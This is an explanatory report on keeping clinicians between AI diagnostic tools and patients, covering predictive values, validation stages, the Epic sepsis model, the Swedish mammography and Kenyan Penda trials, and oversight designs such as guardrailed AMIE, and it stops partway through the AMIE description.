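# Clinicians in the loop of AI diagnostic support, and the risks of giving model outputs directly to patients

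## What decision support is, and who sees its output first

Decision support is software that gives information, a risk estimate or a recommendation to help someone make a health decision. Doctors have used it for decades. The expert systems of the 1980s and 1990s applied "if-then" rules taken from human experts, for example to estimate a person's risk of a heart attack or a fracture (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025, *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'*). Most newer systems use a model that has learned patterns from data. The user used to be a doctor or a nurse, but is now often the patient, who may see a score, an alert or a diagnosis before any clinician does.

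In a hypothetical case, a 41-year-old woman sees her GP after three months of tiredness. Before the appointment, the practice runs a model over its records, and "possible depression" appears on the GP's screen. The GP asks how she sleeps, whether she still enjoys things and whether she has thought of ending her life. The GP also learns that her periods have become heavy. The GP orders a blood count and a thyroid test, explains that low mood and anaemia are both possible causes of the tiredness, and books a follow-up in two weeks.

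The flag could instead go straight to the patient. The same woman wears a smartwatch and has installed an app that infers her mood from her sleep, movement and phone use. At 11:40 p.m. it sends her a notification of possible depression. She is alone, the practice is shut, and the app has no data about her periods. She might ignore the message, lie awake worrying about it, or accept it and stop looking for another cause while her anaemia gets worse. She might also ring the practice in the morning, which she has been putting off since spring. In that case the alert would have helped her in a way that a model on a GP's screen could not, because she would not have gone to the GP without it.

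### From data to action

In both versions, data go into a model, the model produces an output, somebody interprets the output, and somebody acts on it. Olawade, Plabon and colleagues (2026) depict a similar process in *Human in the loop artificial intelligence in healthcare*, with human corrections fed back to improve the model. A clinician can contribute at every step.

The clinician adds a history and an examination to the data. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health* (2026), a guide for primary care, gives the example of Ms A, who is 27 and takes a low dose of the antidepressant citalopram for anxiety. Her score on the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression questionnaire, has risen from 5 to 14, and she feels tired and depleted during the day. A model given only the scores could reasonably flag her. But two of the nine questions are about sleep and tiredness, so exhaustion from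 any cause raises the total. Ms A still enjoys her usual activities, which counts against depression. New colleagues undermine her at work, which may explain why she spends her nights ruminating. Her mother died by suicide, which makes a missed depression more dangerous. A doctor who asks will learn all of this, and a doctor who examines her may find signs that no questionnaire covers, such as pallor or a swollen thyroid.

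A clinician can do less about the model itself, since GPs aren't going to inspect its parameters. But a GP can know which patients the developers had in mind and give the output little weight for someone unlike them, such as a man whose wife died last month or a new mother whose baby keeps her awake.

Lawton and colleagues describe a range of outputs. Some tools only present relevant information, some give a risk score for the clinician to interpret, and some recommend a treatment. In each case the output changes the probabilities in a differential diagnosis, the ranked list of conditions that could explain the symptoms, but it seldom gives a definite answer. The clinician can then order the test that would distinguish between those conditions, which for the tired woman is the blood count.

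An interpretation needs to be explained to the patient. If she is told only "possible depression", she has to guess how likely it is, what else it could be, whether it will go on her record and what to do if she feels worse overnight. A GP can answer those questions in whatever order she asks them, and can see from her face whether she has understood.

When it is time to act, the clinician provides follow-up and accountability. Follow-up lets the clinician catch earlier mistakes. If iron tablets correct the anaemia but the tiredness remains, the GP reconsiders depression. Accountability means that someone has to answer for the decision. Lawton and colleagues staged mock consultations in which NHS clinicians used a simulated AI tool with actors as patients, and both groups agreed that the clinician would be liable, whatever happened. They warn that a company that simply adds a clinician as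 the final checkpoint risks creating a "liability sink", a person who takes the blame for choices others made earlier.

Professional mediation means checking, interpreting and explaining an output, and arranging any follow-up. The description above assumes that the clinician has enough time and attention to do this, which may not be true in a ten-minute appointment.

### Four arrangements

Between the GP's screen and the phone at midnight there are intermediate designs. What separates them is whether a clinician looks, and when.

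| Arrangement | What happens to the flag for depression |
|---|---|
| A clinician reviews every output | The GP sees the flag first and decides what, if anything, to tell the patient |
| A clinician monitors and can intervene | The patient gets the flag at once; a nurse watches a dashboard and can correct it or call her |
| A clinician sees only selected cases | The system passes high or uncertain scores to the GP and answers everyone else itself |
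| No clinician | The phone shows the flag, and the patient decides whether anyone else hears of it |

Only the top row shows a clinician in the loop in the strict sense, where a qualified clinician must review a model's output before it affects a patient's care. Writers often use the phrase more loosely. Olawade and colleagues apply it to any system with human judgement at "critical decision-making points", which could include the third row, depending on who decides which points are critical.

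The looser designs have their own weaknesses. Monitoring happens after the fact, so a nurse who logs on at eight in the morning sees a midnight alert eight hours late. Selection depends on the deferral rule, which determines when the system hands a case to a clinician instead of answering it. If the system wrongly keeps a case, no clinician is there to notice. Each row also covers many possible designs, which differ in how much of the model's work the clinician sees and when.

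The evidence does not yet show that the top row is best. Olawade and colleagues conclude that human and machine together outperform both automation and unaided clinicians, but their review is weak support for that. It is a narrative review that pools no results, and its selection criteria excluded studies that dealt only with fully automated AI, so it largely lacks evidence on automation alone.

Patients care a great deal about whether a doctor is involved. They seem nearly indifferent to whether the doctor makes the decision or can only overrule the AI, although these roles require very different things of the doctor. *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (Thompson, 2026) reports a West Health-Gallup survey of 5,330 US adults. For medical images, 52% were comfortable with a doctor reviewing them with some help from AI, 53% with an AI reviewing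 them while a doctor can override it, and 13% with an AI and no doctor. For decisions about medication, the figures were 45%, 49% and 11%.

### Three kinds of tool

A task-specific model performs one task on one kind of input, such as detecting diabetic eye disease in a photograph of the retina or cancer in a picture of a mole. Its developers can specify in advance what counts as a right answer, which makes the model fairly straightforward for outsiders to test.

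The app in the second version of the story is a sensor-based tracker. Such trackers use passive sensing, which means they infer a person's state from phone or wearable data collected without active input. Mood and fatigue are less clearly defined than retinal disease, which is either visible in a photograph or not. Developers have no such image to check a tracker against, so they usually have to rely on what people report about themselves.

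General chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude take any question in free text, and nobody has to specify the condition beforehand. This makes them useful to a worried person but hard to evaluate. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health* points out that the answer depends heavily on the exact wording of the query, so two patients with the same illness may get different advice because they described it differently.

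A retinal model can send its results to an eye clinic or to a kiosk in a pharmacy, so the kind of tool does not determine who sees its output first. The guide also distinguishes between tools that patients can reach without clinical oversight, which are generally unregulated, and tools inside a health system, such as a chatbot in a hospital's patient portal, which typically fall under privacy law and in some cases under the US Food and Drug Administration. Some doctors also use tools from outside their health system. In a 2025 survey of 2,108 British GPs, described in Nuffield Trust's *How are GPs using AI?*, 11% relied only on AI tools they had found themselves, and another 4% combined such tools with ones from their practice.

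### How often a flag is right

Four quantities describe how well a model performs, and people confuse them constantly.

Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. Most models produce a probability and flag patients above some cut-off. Lowering the cut-off raises sensitivity but reduces specificity, because the model catches more of the depressed patients and also flags more of those who are only tired.

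The woman with the phone wants to know how likely she is to be depressed now that the alert has appeared, and neither number gives that probability. It is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who have the condition. PPV depends on sensitivity ("sens"), specificity ("spec") and prevalence ("prev"), the share of the whole group who have the condition.

The formula takes only a few steps. In any group, a share prev has the condition, and the test flags a fraction sens of them, so true flags make up sens × prev of the group. The remaining share, 1 − prev, does not have it, and the test wrongly flags a fraction 1 − spec of those people. Divide the true flags by all the flags:

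PPV = (sens × prev) / (sens × prev + (1 − spec) × (1 − prev))

As a condition becomes rarer, the share of tested patients who are correctly flagged approaches zero, while the share who are falsely flagged approaches 1 − specificity. The positive predictive value (PPV) therefore falls, and for a rare condition most flags can be false even when the test is good.

This bears directly on who sees the output first. People who go to a GP after three months of tiredness are more likely to be depressed than people who happen to own a smartwatch. Put one model with one sensitivity and one specificity in both places, and a flag on the GP's screen deserves more belief than the same flag on the phone. A company could quote accuracy figures from a clinic quite truthfully and still sell a consumer alert that is usually wrong. (In practice sensitivity and specificity shift between groups too, which complicates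 the comparison further.)

A model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, of all the people to whom it assigns a 30% chance of depression, about 30 in 100 turn out to have it. A poorly calibrated model can still rank patients perfectly. Suppose a well-calibrated model's probabilities were all doubled, so that 30% became 60% and 10% became 20%. If the cut-off were doubled too, the model would flag the same people, with the same sensitivity and specificity. This would not affect a GP who only uses the flag, but a patient who reads "60%" on her phone would think her risk was twice what it is.

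### Who uses these tools now

How many doctors use AI depends on what counts as use. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,692 US physicians in January and February. Of those who answered the question about their practice, 72% had incorporated at least one AI application into their work, up from 38% in 2023. Another 9% were unsure which applications their practice offered. The association combines the two groups as 81% with "any awareness or use", but in its press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, it describes all 81% as using AI. Much of this use has little to do with diagnosis. The most common use is summarizing research and standards of care, at 39%, while assistive diagnosis is at 17%, up from 12% in 2024.

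British GPs reported less use. In the Nuffield Trust survey, 28% used AI in their clinical practice, and 28% of those users applied it to clinical decisions, or about 8% of GPs. These figures are from 2025 and are probably out of date.

Figures are much higher in surveys with looser questions. Thompson also reports a West Health-Gallup survey of 1,007 US clinicians, 89% of whom had used AI for work in the past year, though only 20% had any formal training in it. Among the primary care doctors, 53% had used it to review test results or imaging. The gap between that 53% and the 17% for assistive diagnosis may arise because some doctors occasionally consult a general tool without considering it part of their practice.

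TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* describes a JAMA study of usage logs from OpenEvidence, a platform that answers clinicians' questions from the medical literature. Monthly active users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Treatment and management accounted for 33.1% of physicians' queries, and diagnosis for 13.9%. OpenEvidence supplied the data and employs three of the co-authors, but it did not fund the study.

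Patients are also adopting AI quickly. In a February and March poll, KFF (2026), a US health policy organisation, found that 32% of adults had used AI for health information or advice in the past year, 29% for physical health and 16% for mental health. In a second KFF poll (2026), in May, 29% were monthly users, up from 17% two years before. Gallup surveyed more than 5,500 US adults in late 2025 and found a lower figure, 25%, with most of these users supplementing their care. Help with interpretation is a large part of the appeal. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) lists making one's own diagnosis and learning more about lab results among people's reasons. In KFF's earlier poll, 28% of users said a major reason was that they had received test results before they could discuss them with a clinician.

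Others cannot get to a clinician. One patient quoted in Healthwatch's *AI in NHS care* (2026) could not get an appointment for 12 days and asked ChatGPT instead. King's College London's *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026), a survey of 2,093 adults, found that 15% had used a chatbot for health advice instead of contacting a GP or another NHS service, and 10% had used one for mental health support instead of seeing a trained professional. Among people who had taken health advice from a chatbot, 76% said it had at some point encouraged them to seek professional advice, but 21% had decided against seeking it because of a chatbot's response. Some of their health complaints were surely trivial, but the survey does not show how many.

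Many of these people are already in the fourth arrangement, though nobody designed it. According to KFF, 58% of those who used AI for physical health later followed up with a doctor or other provider, and only 42% of those who used it for mental health later saw a mental health professional. Even when patients see a doctor, the doctor may not learn what they have read. In the American Medical Association survey, 29% of physicians said no patient had ever mentioned using AI.

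## What clinical validation has to show

A GP practice considering a model to flag possible depression needs to know whether the model works on the practice's patients, and whether those patients do better when GPs use it. No single study can answer both questions, so validation proceeds in stages. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a review of tools for choosing heart-rhythm drugs, lists six stages that suit diagnostic tools equally well.

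| Stage | What it can show | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| Internal test, on patients the developers left out of training | Whether the model learned a general pattern or only memorised its examples | Failure at other hospitals, and errors that the training and test data share |
| External validation, on patients from other places or periods | Whether the pattern holds elsewhere | Trouble with live data, such as results that arrive late |
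| Silent trial, on live patients with the output hidden | Whether the model works on data as they come in | How people respond to the output |
| Small supervised live study | Whether clinicians can use the tool, and what they do with it | Rare harms, and modest effects on patients' health |
| Randomised trial | Whether care with the tool has better results than care without it | Very rare or slow harms, and the effects of later versions or other settings |
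| Monitoring after release | Whether performance changes over time | Whether the tool caused a change in patients' health, unless there is a comparison group |

Many models are never externally validated. Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, cite a review of intensive-care models in which about 75% of the studies lacked external validation. A sepsis model is the best-known example of what can happen as a result.

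### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, but the early signs resemble those of many other illnesses. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies electronic records to US hospitals, released a model that scored each hospital patient for sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

Epic claimed in a fact sheet that its sepsis prediction model had an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* (Becker's Hospital Review). The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also written AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

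*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's health system and found an AUC of 0.63. At a cut-off score of 6, the model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations (18%). Sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalisations, and the model missed 1,709 of them. The other 843 were correct alerts, a positive predictive value of 12%. In 660 of those, the patient received timely antibiotics anyway. Only 183 alerts, about one in 38, were for patients with sepsis whose treatment was late.

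Part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came from a disagreement about what counts as sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Epic defined sepsis by billing codes, which the researchers considered imprecise and of little clinical meaning. A model learns from labels that record who had the condition, so if the labels are wrong, it learns to predict the wrong thing. An internal test will not reveal this error, because the developers score the model against the same kind of labels.

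Careful definitions can disagree too. *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance* compares several models under three versions of one standard definition. The worst model had a higher AUC under the most favourable version than the best model had under the least favourable. A buyer who compared two published AUCs could therefore pick the worse product. (Labels for mood and fatigue are shakier still.)

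Another problem was that the model used antibiotics as an input. For example, a doctor might suspect sepsis at 2:00 and start antibiotics, which raise the model's score at 2:15. If the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 5:00, a retrospective test counts the higher score as nearly three hours' warning, although it only reflects the doctor's suspicion. This is called leakage, which means that information about the answer has got into the inputs. A leaky model performs best on patients whose condition clinicians have already recognised, who need the model least.

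A model's performance can also vary between hospitals because of data shift, a difference between the patients or practices in its training data and those where it is later used. One hospital may treat sicker patients than another, or order fewer blood tests. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUC in outside evaluations ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The best of these results alone would have given clinicians little idea of how the model would perform on their own wards.

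Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can tune on data from its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026). Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version at the same sites. Most alerts were still false. With the cut-off set to catch 60% of cases, the positive predictive value was 13% at the University of Michigan and 26% at the best site.

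Catching 60% of cases also required very different cut-offs, 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, even though both had tuned the model locally. If Michigan had used Emory's cut-off, it would have missed far more patients. The Michigan figures also leave out the 30% of its sepsis cases in which patients met the criteria within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available. Epic advises against relying on the score that early.

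By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version. More than 100 organisations were still using the first, four years after the Michigan study.

### Running a model where nobody can see it

The four health systems had already switched on the new version, which complicates the test. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a blood culture and start antibiotics. Both orders are part of the researchers' definition of sepsis, so they can help make the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates did not change after the switch, which is evidence against a large effect. They would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts.

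A silent trial avoids this circularity by hiding the output from the people treating the patient. It also exposes the model to conditions that old records may not capture. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* mentions the mix of cases, variation in how staff acquire images, and the surrounding workflow.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran a silent trial of the second version of Epic's sepsis model at Mass General Brigham, a US group of nine hospitals that had not yet decided whether to use it. They trained the model on local records from 2023 and used it to score 198,494 encounters between March and August 2024. They evaluated the same scores against three established definitions of sepsis. The AUC was 0.94 under the definition that identified 2,366 encounters with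 sepsis, 0.85 under the one that identified 3,881, and 0.89 under the one that identified 5,832.

They also checked for leakage, using the definition that gave an AUC of 0.89. A doctor who orders a lactate test often suspects sepsis already, so the researchers kept only the scores from before the first lactate order, and the AUC fell to 0.75. Leakage may not explain the whole drop. Precision also rose, which suggests that the restriction left a sicker group of patients who are harder to tell apart. Keeping only the scores from before blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics made no difference. Wong and colleagues made a similar check at their four health systems, and the AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. The second version therefore seems to depend less on clinicians' suspicions than the first, though it's unclear how much less.

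The Mass General Brigham figures also illustrate subgroup failure, in which a model performs well on average but badly for a particular group. In 68% of encounters, the patient visited the emergency department and went home, and hardly any of these patients had sepsis. Among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75, compared with 0.89 overall. Much of the model's apparent skill seems to have come from distinguishing patients who could go home from those who needed admission, which emergency doctors can do without much help.

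The AUC was 0.88 for White patients and 0.92 for Black patients, which is somewhat reassuring, but AUC measures only how well the model ranks patients within each group. The same cut-off could still catch a smaller share of cases in one group than in another. The smallest racial category had only 36 cases of sepsis, too few to support a firm conclusion.

A silent trial, in which clinicians don't see the model's output, cannot show what they would have done with it. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an NHS evaluation that hid a tool's findings from radiologists. Hiding the findings prevented automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it, but also made it impossible to measure how strong that bias would have been.

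*Clinical AI Beyond Development* notes that silent trials have no formal guidance and that their terminology and reporting vary widely. Melissa McCradden, who leads a project to write such guidance, wants hospitals to be required to run a silent trial before they adopt a tool, according to the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

### The model, its user and the workflow

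In the 660 Michigan cases where clinicians had given antibiotics in good time, a correct alert added little. A model's value depends on how many cases it catches, which cases its users would otherwise miss, and what they do after an alert. If a model catches 80% of cases and clinicians act on half of its correct alerts, at most 40% of the patients with the condition can benefit. A less accurate model could do more good if clinicians acted on its alerts more often.

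The workflow matters for the same reason. Doctors can easily dismiss a pop-up that interrupts them while they are writing a prescription. In Sepsis Watch, a system described by Nguyen and colleagues, rapid-response nurses review the model's output and decide when to escalate. Patients received antibiotics sooner where hospitals used the system, but this association cannot separate the model's contribution from that of the extra nurses. That may not matter to a hospital considering the whole arrangement, but a hospital that plans to buy the model without the nurses cannot assume that its patients will also be treated sooner.

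Validation therefore has to test the model together with its user and workflow, including when the user is a patient. In an Oxford trial, members of the public using chatbots did much worse than the chatbots did alone. UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, which discusses that trial, calls performance in real-world triage the litmus test for tools that patients use. *AI as an intervention* proposes that developers treat a model as they would a treatment, starting from the patient outcome they want to improve and working back to the prediction that would help.

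A small supervised live study is the first stage that tests clinicians and the tool together. Clinicians use the tool with real patients while researchers record how often the clinicians override it, whether they accept wrong advice and how it affects the rest of their work. The clinic study of AMIE, Google's conversational diagnostic system, belongs to this stage. A study of a hundred patients may reveal that an alert arrives too late to be useful, but it is too small to detect a harm that affects one patient in 5,000.

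### A mammography trial in Sweden

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could safely replace some of the second readings. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the trial's final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to AI-supported screening.

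The trial used Transpara 1.7.0, according to Hall's *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (2026). The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could also use the AI to help find suspicious areas. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial does not show what would happen if the AI cleared women by itself.

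The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are breast cancers that screening did not detect and that are found before the next round. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). AI-supported screening narrowly met the criterion set in advance, which was to rule out a rate more than 20% higher. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so the trial did not establish a reduction, although AusDoc's headline presents the estimated 12% reduction as a finding.

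Breast cancer screening had a sensitivity of 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that AI-supported screening detected 29% more cancers and cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Workload is a process measure, but it is important where radiologists are scarce.

It is less clear how much the extra detections help women. The trial calculated sensitivity over screen-detected and interval cancers together, so the number found at screening follows from the other figures:

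cancers found at screening = interval cancers × sensitivity / (1 − sensitivity)

AI-supported screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without AI. That is about 1.4 more per 1,000, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2. Some of the remaining 1.2 were probably cancers that a later screening round would have found, perhaps at a worse stage. Others might never have caused harm, in which case the women had treatment they didn't need. The published results do not include deaths from breast cancer, which would help to show whether finding the extra cancers benefited women.

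### A language model in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its clinical officers hold a three-year diploma and see patients on their own, often with no senior colleague to consult. Penda built AI Consult, which uses a general language model from OpenAI to check what an officer enters in the record. The tool raises a red alert when something looks wrong or harmful, and the patient never sees the screen.

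*AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) reports that officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. It was a quality-improvement study of about 40,000 visits, and physicians rated the errors. The study depended on an active campaign encouraging officers to use the tool, and OpenAI was a research partner.

In a later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. They randomised the 103 clinical officers rather than the patients, because officers would probably carry what they learned from the AI's advice on one patient over to the next. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

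Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with AI Consult and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The raw rates slightly favour the control group and the adjusted ratio favours the AI, perhaps because the two groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of those in the control group. Neither result establishes a difference. Agweyu and colleagues put the plausible effect at between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

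Other outcomes that patients would notice did not differ either. There were 14 deaths or hospital admissions with AI Consult and 17 without it, and patients were equally satisfied.

The process measures were more favourable. Experts who reviewed 2,000 records were more likely to judge the diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74) and the treatment plan (1.71) appropriate when the officer had used the tool. But the experts saw only the record, and a fuller note can make the same care look better. Correct antibiotic use in feverish patients did not improve, nor did the diagnosis of high blood pressure or of malnutrition in children. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, which more than covered the language model's 4-cent cost.

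The officers' responses to red alerts may partly explain why better advice helped patients so little. Experts reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and rated the AI's output definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92%, and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 4%. The officers followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts considered the officer's choice justified in only 28%. A test of the model alone would have measured the quality of its advice but not how officers responded to it.

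The trial may also have missed some real benefits. Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, heard a whoosh in an infant's chest that she says she would have missed on any other day, and she credits AI Consult for her noticing it (Michigan Public, 2026). A specialist confirmed a heart defect and started treatment. If she had sent the child home, the child might have come to no harm within 14 days, and a trial of this design could have counted the visit as a success.

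A single case is weak evidence of how often this happens. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that detecting a modest difference in deaths and hospital admissions could take more than 100,000 patients. They also point out that Penda already had regular audits and peer review, so the tool may have had less to correct than it would elsewhere.

### After release

A trial tests one version of a tool at one time. Afterwards, the patients change, laboratories replace equipment and clinicians adopt new habits, so the model's performance can drift. Monitoring can catch this if somebody has decided what to measure and what results would lead the hospital to switch the model off, but such planning is rare. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* cites a review of frameworks for introducing clinical AI, in which 84% dealt with planning and only 24% with improvement after deployment.

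When a hospital monitors a model in use, the model's outputs can affect the labels used to judge it, as in any study of a live system. If the model fails to flag a sick patient and nobody orders a test, the patient may be recorded as healthy and the model as correct. To find these misses, the hospital has to check some of the patients the model did not flag.

### How much evidence stops at benchmarks

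Trials like the one in Kenya are rare. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) covers 11,628 records on medical language models in PubMed, a biomedical research database, from January 2023 to June 2026. Only 296, or 2.5%, had a randomised, controlled or prospective design. Of these, 208 were observational studies and 84 were randomised trials. The 11,628 records include reviews and commentaries, which do not test anything, so the share among studies that did test a model is higher. In medical question answering, where benchmarks dominate, nine of 835 records had one of the stronger designs, as did seven of 678 records on systems that act with more autonomy.

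Existing trials often test old models. In early 2023, studies were published an average of about four months after the release of the newest model they named. By mid-2026, that gap had grown to 18 months. Of the randomised trials that named a model, 62% had tested a discontinued model family, and half did not specify the version.

Trials are slow, but Bin Tareaf and colleagues think the choice of model does more to explain why studies test outdated models. Among studies of model families still under development, randomised trials were no further behind than other designs, though the comparison included only 22 trials. The team suggests designing trials so that researchers can replace the model partway through. That would help keep the tested model current, but a newer model would not by itself make clinical officers follow good advice more often.

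The record for medical devices is similar. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* covers every AI device the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared or approved by December 2025. Researchers could link 34 of them to registered prospective trials, and three had studies of outcomes such as death, illness or readmission.

Published results may also make AI look more effective than it is. Han, Acosta and colleagues, in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, found that 81% of 86 trials reported a positive result on their main outcome. Yet Maru and colleagues (2025) found that more than 80% of AI studies completed between 2010 and 2023 had no disclosed findings three years later. These are different sets of studies, and some of the missing results may be positive, but researchers and companies have more reason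 to publish successes than failures.

### What a validation claim must specify

Suppose the company behind the tired woman's smartwatch app advertises that it "detects depression with 90% accuracy". A buyer can't check this claim until the company specifies the user, the setting, the population, the threshold, the comparator and the outcome.

The user could be a GP or the woman herself, and the setting could be a ten-minute appointment or her home at night. The population affects how many of the flags are false. A company that leaves out the threshold could quote the app's sensitivity at one cut-off and its specificity at another. The comparator might be a GP without the app, a simple questionnaire or no care, and an app that beats no care may still be worse than the questionnaire. The outcome could be agreement with a label, a change in what the GP does or an improvement in the woman's health.

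A usable claim would also name the version of the model. It might read: "GPs at 20 English practices saw version 3's flag during appointments with adults who had been tired for at least three months and had an estimated risk above 30%. After six months, these patients had milder symptoms of depression than similar patients whose GPs did not see the flag." A practice could then decide whether its own patients and appointments were similar enough for the result to apply. The company would still have to test the smartwatch alert separately, because it has a different user, setting and population.

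## Ways to place a clinician between the model and the patient

A hospital that has validated a model still has to decide what a clinician will look at, and when. Most designs use one or more of five patterns, each of which lets different errors through.

| Arrangement | What the clinician sees, and when | Errors that can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Second reading | The image or record, along with the model's output, before anyone decides on care | Cases that both miss, and correct alerts that the clinician rejects |
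| Triage of a worklist | Every case, in an order that the model sets | Urgent cases that the model ranks low, which wait longer |
| Approval before release | The model's note and draft advice, after its conversation with the patient and before the patient gets the advice | Wrong or missing facts that the clinician doesn't check, and good advice that the clinician makes worse |
| Live supervision | The conversation as it happens | Mistakes the supervisor doesn't notice, and harm from words the patient has already read |
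| Deferral | Only the cases that the system hands over | Confident mistakes in the cases that the system keeps |

Only second reading and approval before release keep a clinician in the loop in the strict sense. In triage, a radiologist eventually reads every scan, but the model's ranking has already changed how long each patient waited.

### Second readings and worklists

In a second reading, the clinician and the model examine the same case, and each may catch what the other missed. Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca simulated this for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (2026). They showed 20 chest X-rays, half of them with a pneumothorax, to 231 doctors in Turkish emergency departments. For each X-ray, the doctors first said whether they saw a pneumothorax. They then saw the AI's annotation and said whether they would order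 a CT scan.

Five of the X-rays had a subtle pneumothorax (collapsed lung). Doctors missed it in 339 readings, and in 211 of those (62%) they chose a CT scan after seeing the AI's alert. The survey did not ask them again whether the lung had collapsed, so in some of the other 128 readings the doctor may have accepted the diagnosis but seen no need for a scan. In others, the doctor presumably trusted their own reading over a correct alert.

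The AI was right about all 20 X-rays, because Cırıl and colleagues left out any that it had misread. Their simulation therefore shows that doctors will often act on a correct alert, but not how often they would act on a false one. The exact figures are also unreliable, because 30% of the answer pairs were contradictory. For example, a doctor could report a pneumothorax and then answer that the AI had made a scan unnecessary.

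If the doctor commits to an answer before seeing the model's output, the output cannot bias that first reading, but the doctor saves no time. The Swedish mammography trial saved time because the AI replaced one of two human readers for most women.

Triaging a worklist doesn't save reading time either, but it can bring the most urgent cases forward. Suppose a radiologist has 60 head scans to read at five minutes each, and one patient is bleeding into the brain. In random order, the radiologist would finish that patient's scan after about two and a half hours on average. With a model ranking the scans, the radiologist would finish it in five minutes if it were ranked first, and in five hours if it were ranked last. A patient whom the model misses is therefore worse off than with no model, even if the radiologist reads the scan perfectly. A hospital can limit the harm by setting a maximum wait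 for every scan.

### Approval before release: guardrailed AMIE

A chatbot that takes a medical history is harder to supervise, because it might tell the patient its conclusions during the conversation. One solution is to let it ask questions but reserve all individual medical advice for a clinician, who reviews the case afterwards. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) calls this asynchronous oversight. The clinician doesn't have to be free when the patient is, so a patient can use the chatbot at night and a clinician can review the case in the morning.

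Guardrailed AMIE, or g-AMIE, is a version of Google's AMIE that works this way. Suppose the tired 41-year-old woman uses it at home. During intake, a dialogue agent (a language model with its own set of instructions) asks about her main complaint, other symptoms, past illnesses, family history and medicines. Before each reply, the agent updates a summary of her answers and uses it to choose the next question. Intake ends when the agent has enough information for a first differential diagnosis or reaches a limit on the number of turns.

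The agent then tests the differential. If its list contains depression, anaemia and an underactive thyroid, it asks questions that would help distinguish between them, such as whether her periods have changed. It revises the list after each answer and stops when its confidence is high or it reaches another turn limit. It then shows her a summary of what she has said and asks her to confirm or correct it. It also asks whether she has any other questions and tells her that a physician will receive the transcript.

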